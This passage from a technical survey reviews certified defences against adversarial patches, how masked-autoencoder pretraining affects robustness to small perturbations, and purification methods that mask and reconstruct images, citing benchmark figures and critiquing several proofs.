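The networks and their training differ between rows, so small gaps in the results mean little. But the methods that hide a small region are clearly more accurate than those that show only a small region. PatchCleanser lowers its transformer's clean accuracy by less than one point and certifies about three quarters of the images it classifies correctly. That transformer still classifies those images correctly when any two regions in the mask set are removed, which is direct evidence of label redundancy in the worst case rather than on average.

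### Recent claims and remaining limits

CertMask uses only one round of masks, which overlap so that each possible patch lies completely under k of them, with k set to 6 in the main experiments. If the classifier's labels for the masked images disagree and one class has exactly k votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The rule is based on the classifier giving the correct label under all k masks that hide the patch, while it may give the attacker's label under the others.

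The four theorems in the main part of the paper establish how many masks are needed to cover every patch, but not that the voting rule returns the correct label. The rule as described can fail. Suppose a seventh mask hides all but a thin edge of the patch and also gives the correct label, while all the other masks give the attacker's label. The correct label then has seven votes instead of six, so the rule returns the attacker's label. Lyu and colleagues therefore claim the 75.5% as a guarantee without having established it. Checking for agreement under single masks is enough to *detect* a patch, but not to recover the correct label. Zhou and colleagues explain that the mask covering the patch would restore the original label and break the agreement.

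MRCert addresses a different limitation. Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean test images, but the user of a deployed camera system doesn't know whether an image already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual two-mask test can't certify an adversarially patched version of a certified image. The test requires every masked image to have the same label as the unmasked one, but the mask that hides the patch restores the original label. PatchCleanser may return the correct label for the attacked image, but its user has no guarantee that the label is correct.

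A certificate for an image that may already be patched must hold for every image that differs from it by one patch, because the original is one of them. Some of these images contain two patches, the existing one and another elsewhere, so MRCert uses up to four masks. If an image appears to be patched, MRCert looks for a first mask such that the predicted label stays the same when any three more are added.

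In a test with actual attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs, using 16-by-16-pixel patches, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images whose patch had fooled the underlying network, while PatchCURE certified none. MRCert's condition for certification is stricter, so its ordinary certified accuracy is lower. With 32-pixel patches, only 15.6% of clean test images have a guarantee that every patched version will also receive a certificate.

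Band voting can provide this kind of certificate without modification. If the votes on an attacked image have a lead above 2t, every image that differs from it in one patch gets the same label, including the original. A recent transformer-based version certified 12.1% of images this way at the same patch size, with a clean accuracy of 71.4%. In either case, the certificate shows that the patch didn't change the label, but the network may have misclassified the original image too.

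All of these guarantees assume a maximum patch size, and usually a single patch. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that such assumptions often fail in practice, for example in medical images, where artefacts may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places. In the earlier example, two patches of 32 pixels can touch 100 bands, so the required lead doubles to more than 200 of the 224 votes.

### Why small changes to every pixel escape the guarantees

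The proofs all depend on some views being free of altered pixels. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can change every pixel slightly, leaving no such view. All 224 bands then contain altered pixels, so the attacker might change every vote, and no lead is large enough to guarantee the result. Every random sample of pixels also contains altered ones, which makes Δ equal to 1. No PatchCleanser mask covers the change, because it spans the whole image.

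Label redundancy can't make up for this, because the attacker can reverse any extra votes in the same way, as with the tinted squares. A guarantee against such changes has to limit how much a slight change in a view's pixels can alter its vote, as certificates based on Gaussian noise do for L2 changes.

Levine and Feizi say that their method gives no guarantee in this case. When they tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 images, band voting was somewhat less accurate under an L-infinity attack than an undefended network was. They computed the attack on a substitute that outputs probabilities instead of votes, so a better attack might lower band voting's accuracy further.

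## How masked-autoencoder pretraining changes adversarial robustness

Voting over partial views gives no guarantee against slight changes to every pixel, so resistance to such changes has to come from the network itself. In a direct comparison with other kinds of pretraining, a network pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to predict most of an image from a quarter of its patches, was the easiest to fool. This is surprising because a network that has learned how the parts of an image fit together might be expected to ignore faint alterations that don't fit.

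### Five kinds of pretraining compared

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023), Huang, Dong and colleagues compared five versions of the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which differed in how they were first trained:

- **Supervised** training uses labels from the start.
- **MoCo v3** learns without labels to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar outputs, and different photographs different ones.
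- **BEiT** hides patches, as MAE does, but predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its colours. A separate network, trained beforehand, assigns the codes from a fixed list.
- **PeCo** works like BEiT, with a list of codes designed to reflect what a patch depicts.
- **MAE** predicts the colour values themselves.

Pretraining with each of the three masked methods took 800 passes through the training images. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained networks on labeled ImageNet images and attacked the resulting classifiers, which receive complete images.

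| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

MAE was more accurate than the supervised network on clean images, but 11.9 points less accurate under PGD at 0.5/255, which is only an eighth of the usual 4/255 budget for ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, all five networks scored 0.4% or less, so none of them would be safe to use against an attacker. The PGD comparison only shows which networks fail at slightly smaller changes to the image.

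The order of the other four depends on the attack. PeCo came second under PGD at 0.5/255 but fell below the supervised network and BEiT under AutoAttack. MAE was last or tied for last in every test.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven methods that learn without labels, not including MAE, mostly using ResNet-50. MoCo v3 also did best here. When only a linear layer was trained on top of the frozen pretrained network, a range of attacks lowered MoCo v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.6% to 40.5%, and a supervised network's from 76.1% to 34.5%. The advantage over supervised training narrowed considerably when the networks were fine-tuned on other image datasets.

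Robustness also varied widely among methods with similar objectives. The first version of MoCo lost 71% of its accuracy under attack and the third lost 46%, although both learn by comparing altered photographs. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to extra layers used during pretraining and to larger batches. The robustness of a single MAE therefore can't be taken as representative of all masked pretraining.

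### The frequency explanation

An image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad changes, such as the step from sky to ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur or camera noise. Huang and colleagues argue that MAE has to predict exact colours, so it learns to rely on medium and high frequencies. A model that predicts a code for each patch instead only has to capture roughly what the patch contains. Ordinary attacks on photographs mostly alter medium and high frequencies, so a network that relies on those frequencies should be easier to fool.

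They tested this by removing all but the lowest frequencies from ImageNet photographs. The filter kept a disc in the frequency plane with a radius between 10 and 30. In an image 224 pixels wide, a radius of 30 keeps only waves at least 7 pixels long, which make up less than 6% of the frequencies. MAE did worse than the other networks on the filtered photographs, although only PeCo had beaten it on the originals.

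The gradient of MAE's loss with respect to each frequency in the image was relatively larger at medium and high frequencies, so small changes at those frequencies affected its output more.

In both tests, the network most dependent on fine detail was also the easiest to fool, but the tests compared only five networks, which differ in other ways too. BEiT and PeCo get their codes from networks that had already learned from images, a source of knowledge that MAE lacks. Fine-tuning may also matter. Huang and colleagues found that an attack disturbed MAE's features much more than BEiT's or PeCo's in the last three layers, but about equally in the earlier ones. They suggest that fine-tuning has to change MAE's last layers more because predicting pixels is so different from classifying. They add that researchers often fine-tune MAE with higher learning rates in its pretrained layers. If fine-tuning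 is the cause, a different recipe might remove some of the weakness without changing what the network predicts in pretraining.

Predicting pixels doesn't obviously favour fine detail. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so most of the variation in a photograph is at low frequencies, and a squared-error loss gives the most weight to the largest errors. Where an MAE can't predict the detail, it minimises the loss by predicting a blur. However, the MAE in this comparison predicts colour values that have been normalised by subtracting each patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the patch's overall brightness and magnifies faint texture, which could account for some of the reliance on detail. Pretraining the same MAE with and without normalisation would show how much.

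The best evidence that the prediction target matters comes from a variant of MAE that Huang and colleagues built for comparison. It adds a second loss, which compares the reconstruction with the original using the features of a small pretrained transformer. Accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, slightly above the supervised network. Accuracy also rose from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack and from 83.6% to 83.9% on clean images. Changing the target can therefore remove much of MAE's disadvantage. This doesn't show that frequencies are the reason, because the small transformer adds knowledge about images as well as changing the target. If the frequency explanation is right, the variant should also do better than the original MAE on photographs without fine detail.

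Huang and colleagues also found that perturbations against the supervised network were strongest around the object, while those against MAE were spread more evenly over the image. The variance of the perturbation was 1.77 × 10⁻⁴ for the supervised network and 1.54 × 10⁻⁴ for MAE. A network that uses evidence from the whole image can cope well with missing patches, but an L-infinity attacker can alter all of that evidence at once. This can't be the main explanation for MAE's weakness, though, because the variance for PeCo was nearly as low, at 1.66 × 10⁻⁴, and PeCo was among the hardest to fool with PGD.

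### Adding a pattern to the image before classifying it

Huang and colleagues used the frequency explanation to design a defence that needs no adversarial training and leaves the network unchanged. It adds a learned pattern, called a prompt, to the medium and high frequencies of each image. The aim is to fill those frequencies with something useful and leave the attacker less room there. If F converts an image x to frequencies and F⁻¹ converts it back, the altered image is

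x′ = F⁻¹(F(x) + m · p(x))

where p(x) is the prompt chosen for the image and m sets its low frequencies to zero. The method works like this:

1. Sort the training images into 1,000 clusters, according to their features in the MAE encoder.
2. For each cluster, learn one prompt that makes the classifier more accurate on the cluster's images, using their labels.
3. For a new image, find the nearest cluster and add its prompt.
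4. Classify the image with and without the prompt, and add the two outputs.

At 1/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 1.9% to 69.3%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.0% to 15.9%.

The attacks behind these figures weren't adaptive. Picking the nearest cluster is an all-or-nothing choice, so the attacker had no useful gradient for working out how a change to the image would affect the choice of prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Gumbel-softmax, which picks clusters partly at random and lets gradients pass through. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 53.8% under PGD and from 15.9% to 14.0% under AutoAttack, but rose from 56.8% to 68.6% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

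They conclude that the robustness doesn't come from obscured gradients, since much of it remained. But the 15-point drop under PGD suggests that the original choice hid useful information from the attacker, and PGD still missed most of the adversarial images that AutoAttack found. The figure to use is therefore 14.0%, which is an upper bound measured at a quarter of the usual budget. A fully adaptive attack would average its gradients over many random choices and also try to push the image into a cluster with an unhelpful prompt.

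Such an attack would matter because the defence learns its prompts with labels, so the prompt for a cluster can act as a hint about the most common class in that cluster. If the attacker doesn't know how to change an image's cluster, the hint remains correct. This may be part of why separate prompts did so much better than one prompt for all images, which scored 35.2% under PGD and 3.8% under AutoAttack. Hints can't be the whole explanation, since prompts restricted to the lower frequencies scored only 2.6% under PGD. The prompts' frequencies clearly matter too, as Huang and colleagues' account predicts.

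### Blur and missing patches

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) view MAE more favourably in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, calling its features quite robust. They fine-tuned a network of the same size, ViT-B, and tested it on 50 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. It classified 89.8% correctly with slight blur and 80.8% with the strongest blur, which averages over squares of 11 by 11 pixels.

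Shrivastava and colleagues then masked the patches that received the most attention. Accuracy remained high with half of the patches masked, dropped sharply when more than 60% were masked, and was 60.8% with 90% masked. They conclude that the network can recognise an image from whichever patches are left.

They link this tolerance to the network's features. When they masked the same image in 100 random ways, the feature vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. They also compared the features of blurred and clean images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At the strongest blur, it averaged about 0.92 for images the network still classified correctly and 0.29 for those it got wrong. The pretrained encoder also combines distant patches from its first layer onwards, at an average distance of 80 to 120 pixels, while an ordinary vision transformer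 starts with closer ones. This fits the theory that hiding patches pushes a network towards learning long-range structure.

These results are compatible with MAE's weakness under attack, because blur and masking remove evidence, while an attack adds false evidence. A network can rely on fine detail when it is present, which lets an attacker mislead it, and on coarse shapes when blur has removed the detail. The corruption tests by Shrivastava and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Accuracy stayed above 75% for many kinds of damage, including defocus, fog-like weather effects and JPEG compression, but fell more steeply with added noise, which puts new content into the high frequencies.

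The blur result can be consistent with the filter test, in which MAE did worse than the other networks on images without fine detail. The filter test compared networks, while Shrivastava and colleagues blurred images for only one, and others might have kept even more of their accuracy. Blur also weakens fine detail without removing it completely, and a test with ten classes is much smaller than one with 1,000.

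Masking the most attended patches isn't a worst-case test, although Shrivastava and colleagues describe it as adversarial. Patches that seem important to a network can be unnecessary, as Shi and colleagues found with a different score and a supervised network.

### A frozen MAE among 36 models

Fine-tuning changes MAE's features, so tests on fine-tuned networks don't show how robust the original features were. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models, including a frozen MAE with a linear layer trained on top. They changed ImageNet photographs in large, visible ways without using gradients, for example by shifting the colours, laying semi-transparent shapes over the image, or cutting out the object and placing it on a new background.

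The table shows four models pretrained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million standard training images. Except for clean accuracy, each figure is the share of a model's correctly classified photographs that it misclassified after the change, so lower is better.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Colour and brightness | Circles over the image | Polygons over the image | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
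| MAE, frozen | 52.3% | 21.4% | 90.4% | 89.1% | 60.5% |
| DINO, frozen | 75.9% | 10.7% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 24.8% |
| BEiT v2, fine-tuned | 85.5% | 4.1% | 30.9% | 34.0% | 28.7% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 80.0% | 7.4% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 19.7% |

MAE had the highest failure rate of all 36 models in each of these four categories. Even a plain black background, with the object untouched, made it misclassify 46.5% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly.

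But the frozen MAE was also by far the least accurate of these four on clean photographs. A small disturbance is enough to make a classifier fail on an image it barely got right, so MAE's failures may come from a poor fit between its features and a linear layer. These features are known to need fine-tuning before they classify well. BEiT v2, which also learned by predicting hidden patches, did much better after fine-tuning, so masked pretraining in general isn't the cause.

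Zimmerli and colleagues found that model size mattered more than the amount of training data. In their combined fit, the failure rate was 12.5 points lower for a model ten times as large, but only half a point lower for one trained on ten times as much data. They also concluded that the type of training had a limited effect. Model size can't explain MAE's weakness in Huang's comparison, because all five networks there had the same design.

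### Diffusion models as a comparison

Diffusion models also learn by restoring images, but they remove noise from a complete image instead of filling in missing patches. Their target is as detailed as MAE's, since they predict the noise at every pixel. If they turn out to be robust, then a detailed target alone isn't enough to make a network fragile.

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) claim that pretrained diffusion models provide features that help classifiers resist adversarial attacks. They add noise to the image, run it through a frozen diffusion model, and train a small classifier on the features from one of the model's middle blocks. On ImageNet, one version had an accuracy of 61.9% on clean images and 46.3% under a ten-step PGD attack.

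These results are too unreliable to count against the frequency explanation until someone runs an adaptive attack, which is needed because the classifier adds random noise to its input. The paper also doesn't state how large a change the ImageNet attack could make. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the ten-step attack hardly worked. One classifier scored 77.0% on clean images and 77.4% under that attack, but 49.2% under a 20-step version and 5.0% under AutoAttack. Other classifiers did better under AutoAttack than under APGD, one of its components, which can't happen if both tests use the same images and budget.

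### Pretraining on attacked images

Adding an attacker to the pretraining is a more direct way to make an MAE robust. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, give the encoder attacked patches and ask for the clean image. One training step goes like this:

1. Mask 75% of the patches.
2. Change the visible patches within a budget of 8/255, in the direction that makes the reconstruction worse. This takes a single gradient step and no labels.
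3. Run the encoder on the altered patches to get the features z, and let the decoder reconstruct the image.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error against the *clean* image x, plus a penalty on how much information z contains about the attacked input.

With δ for the attacker's change and I for mutual information (the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another), the loss is

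loss = squared error between reconstruction and x + λ · I(x + δ; z)

The penalty is meant to make the encoder forget the perturbation. The argument is easiest to see by splitting the information into two parts:

I(x + δ; z) = I(x; z) + I(δ; z | x)

The first part is the information the features contain about the clean image, and the second is the information they contain about the perturbation once the clean image is known. Reconstructing the clean image requires the first part to be large, so if the total must also be small, the second part has to shrink. Xu and colleagues use a simpler version of this split that assumes the perturbation is independent of the image. The version above doesn't need that assumption, which is false for an attacker's perturbation.

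They also prove a lower bound on how much information the features carry about the attacked input. The bound depends on the probability p that an ordinary classifier gives the attacked image and its reconstruction different labels. For ten equally common labels, it is 3.3 bits when p is 0 and falls to zero at p = 0.9. So if the features carry little information, the classifier must often label the reconstruction differently from the attacked image. But random labels would also disagree 90% of the time. The bound therefore doesn't show whether the features have lost just the perturbation or the whole picture, and the reconstruction loss has to prevent the latter.

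Xu and colleagues pretrain with MIMIR, then adversarially train on labelled images. The table compares starting points for a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on ImageNet, each followed by the same 100 passes of adversarial training.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| Supervised, on clean images | 67.0% | 33.7% |
| MAE | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| MIMIR | 71.0% | 37.2% |

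With adversarial training, plain MAE was a better starting point than supervised pretraining, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps any pattern that predicts the label, however brittle. Adversarial training discourages brittle patterns, and the MAE features that remain are apparently useful. So the weakness Huang and colleagues found applies to MAE followed by ordinary fine-tuning, and isn't a fixed property of features learned by predicting pixels.

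MIMIR itself added 1.6 points over plain MAE. Using a stronger attack and 300 passes instead of 100 in the later adversarial training added another 8.9 points, bringing the result to 46.1%. A larger network, ViT-B, reached 54.3%, compared with 50.3% for an earlier method with equally long adversarial training. On other designs, MIMIR scored about the same as the earlier best results, with 55.9% against 56.2% for Swin-B and 48.8% against 48.6% for a small ConvNeXt.

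The adversarial training after pretraining is essential. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S on clean ImageNet images, it scored 0.18% under PGD after MIMIR pretraining and 0.05% after plain MAE pretraining. Huang and colleagues had followed a similar adversarial pretraining with ordinary fine-tuning, and their network scored 0.0% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Yagoda and colleagues list three older methods of the same kind, which scored between 3% and 18% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning does not train the network to stay resistant to attack, and the network evidently loses most of its resistance.

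Xu and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on MIMIR, one that also increases the information that MIMIR penalizes and one that targets the features directly. For ViT-S on CIFAR-10, the first lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 56.3%, and the second was much weaker than ordinary PGD. Adaptive attacks matter less here than for the frequency prompts because the finished classifier is an ordinary transformer with no masks, random choices or added patterns, so its standard gradients are accurate.

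### Gaussian noise and a certified radius

Pretraining can use random noise instead of adversarial perturbations, which leads to a robustness guarantee. In *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification* (2023), Wu, Ye and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every pixel value, mask some patches, and train the network to reconstruct the clean image. The encoder then becomes part of a *smoothed* classifier, which labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label.

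Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the leading class gets a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. No change with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the smoothed classifier's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so it is 0 for one half, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

An attacker's change δ shifts all the noisy copies by a distance ‖δ‖. In the proof's worst case, where the leading class loses the largest share of the copies, its region ends at a flat boundary and the copies move straight towards that boundary. Its share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches one half exactly when ‖δ‖ equals R. As with votes over random pixels, p is an estimate from a sample.

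With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 99%, the radius is about 0.58. Unlike the certificates from band voting, this one covers changes to every pixel, but only very small ones. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by ε gives an L2 size of 388ε, so a radius of 0.58 covers an L-infinity change of only about 0.4/255, a tenth of the usual budget.

More noise makes the radius larger for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.25, the noise typically changes each value by about 64 on the 0–255 scale, and an ordinary classifier performs poorly on such images. Pretraining on noisy images is meant to solve this problem. Noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while photographs have little high-frequency content, so the noise hides fine detail first. The encoder has to rely more on coarse structure, even though its target is still raw pixels. If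 reliance on fine detail makes MAE fragile, changing the input may help as much as changing the target.

### How much the masking contributes

MIMIR's gains come from a combination of masking, perturbed inputs, the information penalty and long pretraining, some of which can be separated using its CIFAR-10 results. With adversarial training alone, ViT-S had 26.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Plain MAE pretraining beforehand raised this to 50.5%, and MIMIR pretraining raised it to 53.2%. Plain MAE accounts for about 24 of the 27 percentage points gained.

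Much of the robust accuracy may come from having a network that classifies well, so masking doesn't necessarily make features robust. Vision transformers learn poorly from small datasets such as CIFAR-10 without pretraining, and clean accuracy also rose from 75.4% to 86.0%. On ImageNet, which has far more images, MAE improved robust accuracy by only 4.2 points over no pretraining and 1.9 points over supervised pretraining.

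The attacked inputs and the penalty also had modest effects. In a test with a tiny transformer on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 42.3% after plain MAE, 46.3% with attacked inputs added, and 47.6% with the penalty as well. All three versions masked the images, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of masking.

Measuring the effect of masking itself would require pretraining a network to restore clean images from attacked or noisy ones with nothing masked, then giving it the same adversarial training. The comparison should also account for computing time. Masking 75% of the patches greatly reduces the computation needed for each pass through the data, so it may improve robustness mainly by making 800 passes practical.

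## Removing perturbations by masking and reconstructing the input

A masked autoencoder can also clean images before they reach a classifier, which, unlike pretraining, leaves the classifier unchanged. The defender hides patches that an attacker may have altered, has the autoencoder predict them from the remaining patches, and classifies the reconstructed image. This is a form of *adversarial purification*, the term for any method that cleans an image before classification.

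Masking and reconstruction suits defense against adversarial patches because, if the mask covers the altered patch, the network predicts the hidden content from unaltered patches alone. An L-infinity attacker can alter every patch, however, so the network has to predict the hidden patches from visible ones that are also perturbed.

### Predicting from altered patches

In the earlier example of tinted squares, an attacker reverses the tint of all 196 squares. Suppose a defender hides 147 of them and uses a network to predict their tint from the other 49. The visible squares all have the reversed tint, so an accurate network will restore that tint in the hidden squares.

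Reconstruction removes fine, irregular perturbations better than smooth ones. Suppose an attacker moves each pixel up or down by ε in an irregular pattern, and the network predicts a missing pixel as the average of four visible neighbours. The four changes partly cancel, leaving a typical error of ε/2. If all four neighbours move in the same direction, the predicted pixel moves by the full ε. An attacker who knows about the reconstruction therefore has a reason to use smoother changes.

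A real masked autoencoder (MAE) can do worse than this simple average. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that invisible perturbations badly damaged an MAE's reconstructions. In one clean photograph, the network rebuilt a hidden patch mainly from nearby patches and one similar patch. In the attacked version, it gave more weight to distant patches that looked quite different.

Even a small leftover perturbation can matter. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, show this with a linear classifier that has n weights of average size m. An attack that moves every input value by ε in the most harmful direction changes the output by

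εmn

If purification shrinks the perturbation everywhere to a fraction s of its size, the change is sεmn. If it instead leaves the perturbation intact on a fraction s of the image and removes it from the rest, the expected change is also sεmn. For this classifier, perfectly restoring half of the patches therefore reduces the expected change by the same amount as halving the perturbation over the whole image.

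Reducing a perturbation from 16/255 to 1/255 leaves a sixteenth of its effect. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, an attack of 1/255 defeated all five networks almost completely. The remainder of a larger attack is less precisely aimed than an attack computed at 1/255, but it may still be enough to defeat a network.

A higher mask ratio replaces more of the perturbed pixels, but the pixels left visible keep their perturbations. The network also has less of the image to reconstruct from, so its predictions become blurrier, and it may fill in a hidden bird with sky.

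### Filling gaps without a neural network

Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed an early version in 2018. They dropped pixels at random and looked for an image z that matches the remaining pixels of x and has little *total variation*, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a simple form, the task is to minimise

sum over kept pixels i of (zᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ · sum over neighbouring pixels i, j of |zᵢ − zⱼ|

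where λ sets how smooth the result should be. The second term expresses the expectation that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and it removes isolated speckles. But adding the same amount to every pixel leaves all the differences unchanged, so a uniform shift passes through in full.

ME-Net (2019) also drops random pixels, but it fills the gaps with a low-rank matrix, whose rows are all mixtures of the same few patterns. A 224 by 224 matrix of rank 10 has only 4,380 free numbers, compared with 50,176 pixels, so it can't reproduce most irregular noise. A uniform shift can still be reproduced because it raises the rank by at most one.

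Neither the total-variation defence nor ME-Net withstood attacks that took the reconstruction into account. Athalye and colleagues reduced the total-variation defence's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented ME-Net in 2020.

### Rebuilding every patch from the others

A single mask leaves the attacker's pixels in the visible patches. MAEDefense deals with this by using two complementary masks, so that each patch is hidden under one of them. The method of Liu and colleagues, IMPure, extends the idea to any number of groups:

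1. Divide the patches at random into S groups of equal size.
2. Run the encoder on each group separately, so that perturbations in one group can't affect the features of another.
3. For each group in turn, replace its features with mask tokens and have the decoder rebuild its patches from the other groups.
4. Put the rebuilt groups together and classify the resulting image.

With four groups, the network rebuilds each patch from the other three quarters of the image, so none of the attacker's pixels remains in its original place. The perturbation can still affect a rebuilt patch through similar patches elsewhere in the image. To counter this, Liu and colleagues mix parts of the attacked image back into the purified one during training, so that the network learns to produce patches that compensate for the remaining perturbation. They train it to match the clean image in both its pixels and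 the features that another network, VGG19, extracts.

IMPure was tested on ImageNet with perturbations of 16/255, using only photographs that the undefended classifier labelled correctly. With Inception v3 as the classifier, IMPure raised accuracy under PGD from 0.04% to 75.0%. Under the most damaging of the nine attacks, accuracy was 58.5%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 100% to 87.3% because IMPure replaces every patch with a prediction.

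The attacker in this test knew the classifier but not the purifier. The purifier was also trained on images altered by the same nine attacks used in the test. The results show that it can undo attacks it was trained on when they target only the classifier.

### Masking only during training

The masked autoencoder purifier, or MAEP, of Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, hides nothing when it purifies an image. Masking is only part of its training:

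1. Attack a training image x to get an altered version x′.
2. Mask half of the patches of x′, each only 2 by 2 pixels.
3. Have the autoencoder output a complete image from the visible half.
4. Reduce the absolute difference between this output and the clean image x, on visible and masked patches alike.

With M for the mask, f for the encoder and g for the decoder, the loss is

‖x − g(f(M ⊙ x′))‖₁

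The network thus learns to clean the visible patches and predict the masked ones. On CIFAR-10, with WideResNet-28-10, a standard convolutional classifier, MAEP had 92.3% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Chen and Lu state that the setting was non-adaptive, meaning that the attack didn't account for the purifier.

They also varied the mask ratio used in training, which gives a direct estimate of how much masking contributes. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with two patch sizes.

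| Patches masked in training | Clean accuracy, 2-pixel patches | AutoAttack, 2-pixel patches | Clean accuracy, 4-pixel patches | AutoAttack, 4-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 86.8% | 91.0% | 84.9% |
| 25% | 93.1% | 84.4% | 90.8% | 85.1% |
| 50% | 92.3% | 88.7% | 92.1% | 80.2% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 78.7% | 92.8% | 62.6% |

In the best setting, masking raises MAEP's robust accuracy from 86.8% to 88.7%. With the larger patches, masking half of the image lowers robust accuracy by almost five points. Most of MAEP's effect therefore comes from learning to turn attacked images into clean ones, which doesn't require predicting hidden patches. The choice of error measure matters far more than masking. When Chen and Lu used squared instead of absolute differences, accuracy under attack fell from 88.7% to 69.7%.

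On CIFAR-100, MAEP was more accurate under AutoAttack (76.2%) than on clean images (73.7%). Chen and Lu suggest that the purifier mainly learns the step from an attacked image to a clean one, and so makes a similar correction to images that don't need it. The perturbation may also reveal the correct label, because an attack on the classifier alone moves the image away from its correct class, and a purifier trained on such attacks can learn to recognise and reverse that change. An attacker who takes the purifier into account would produce different perturbations.

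A version of MAEP trained only on CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, it scored 70.6% under a non-adaptive AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 73.9% for a version trained on ImageNet. It can't have learned what most ImageNet objects look like from ten classes of tiny pictures, so it probably relies much more on local regularities in textures and perturbations than on the long-range structure that a model is supposed to learn when a large share of the image is masked.

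### Adjusting the image until its patches fit together

Dou and colleagues use predictions in a different way. Their method, AMRM-Pure, keeps the input image and adjusts its pixels until a masked autoencoder can predict its patches more accurately:

1. Mask some of the patches and have the network predict them from the others.
2. Measure the squared error between the predictions and the masked patches of the input image.
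3. Compute how this error depends on every pixel, and move each pixel one small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Limit the total change to a fixed budget and repeat.

This defense uses PGD, usually an attack method, to adjust the image so that the MAE reconstructs it better. It also avoids the blur of ordinary MAE output, because the classifier receives the adjusted image instead of the reconstruction.

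Dou and colleagues want to restore the attention weights that the clean image would produce, but the defender doesn't have that image, so they lower the reconstruction error instead. They offer a proof that a larger change in attention sets a higher minimum for the error. However, the proof replaces the squared length of a sum with the sum of the squared lengths, which can fail when the parts point in opposite directions. For example, an attack could lower the error while changing the attention by shifting the prediction closer to the hidden patches. Their measurements are better evidence, because error and attention change rose together as attacks got stronger and fell together during purification.

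The reconstruction error is computed from the attacked image alone, so the method can detect a perturbation only if it makes the patches harder to predict from one another. In the tinted squares, the reversed tint is the same everywhere, so there is no inconsistency between patches to correct.

Dou and colleagues tested two networks as the purifier: an ordinary MAE and MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained on partly masked images. The attacker could compute gradients through the purifier and classifier together, average them over 20 random draws, and take 200 steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the MAE version had 88.6% clean accuracy and 40.5% robust accuracy, while the MaskDiT version had 92.0% and 50.6%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the corresponding figures were 67.5% and 24.8% for the MAE version and 75.5% and 32.3% for the MaskDiT version.

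Part of the gain with MaskDiT seems to come from the adjustment procedure. When Dou and colleagues used the same network as an ordinary diffusion purifier, which adds noise to the image and then removes it, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.0%.

Fine-tuning the purifiers on images that fooled the purifier and classifier together raised the MaskDiT version's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 62.1%. This fine-tuning is a form of adversarial training, so the 11.5-point gain doesn't measure the benefit of redundancy. Under AutoAttack, the fine-tuned version scored 75.8%, compared with 63.4% for an adversarially trained classifier of the same design. However, a stronger attack had already lowered the purifier's score to 62.1%, so that is the figure to use. It makes the purifier about as robust as the adversarially trained classifier, which was trained on a million additional images.

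### Purifiers under adaptive attack

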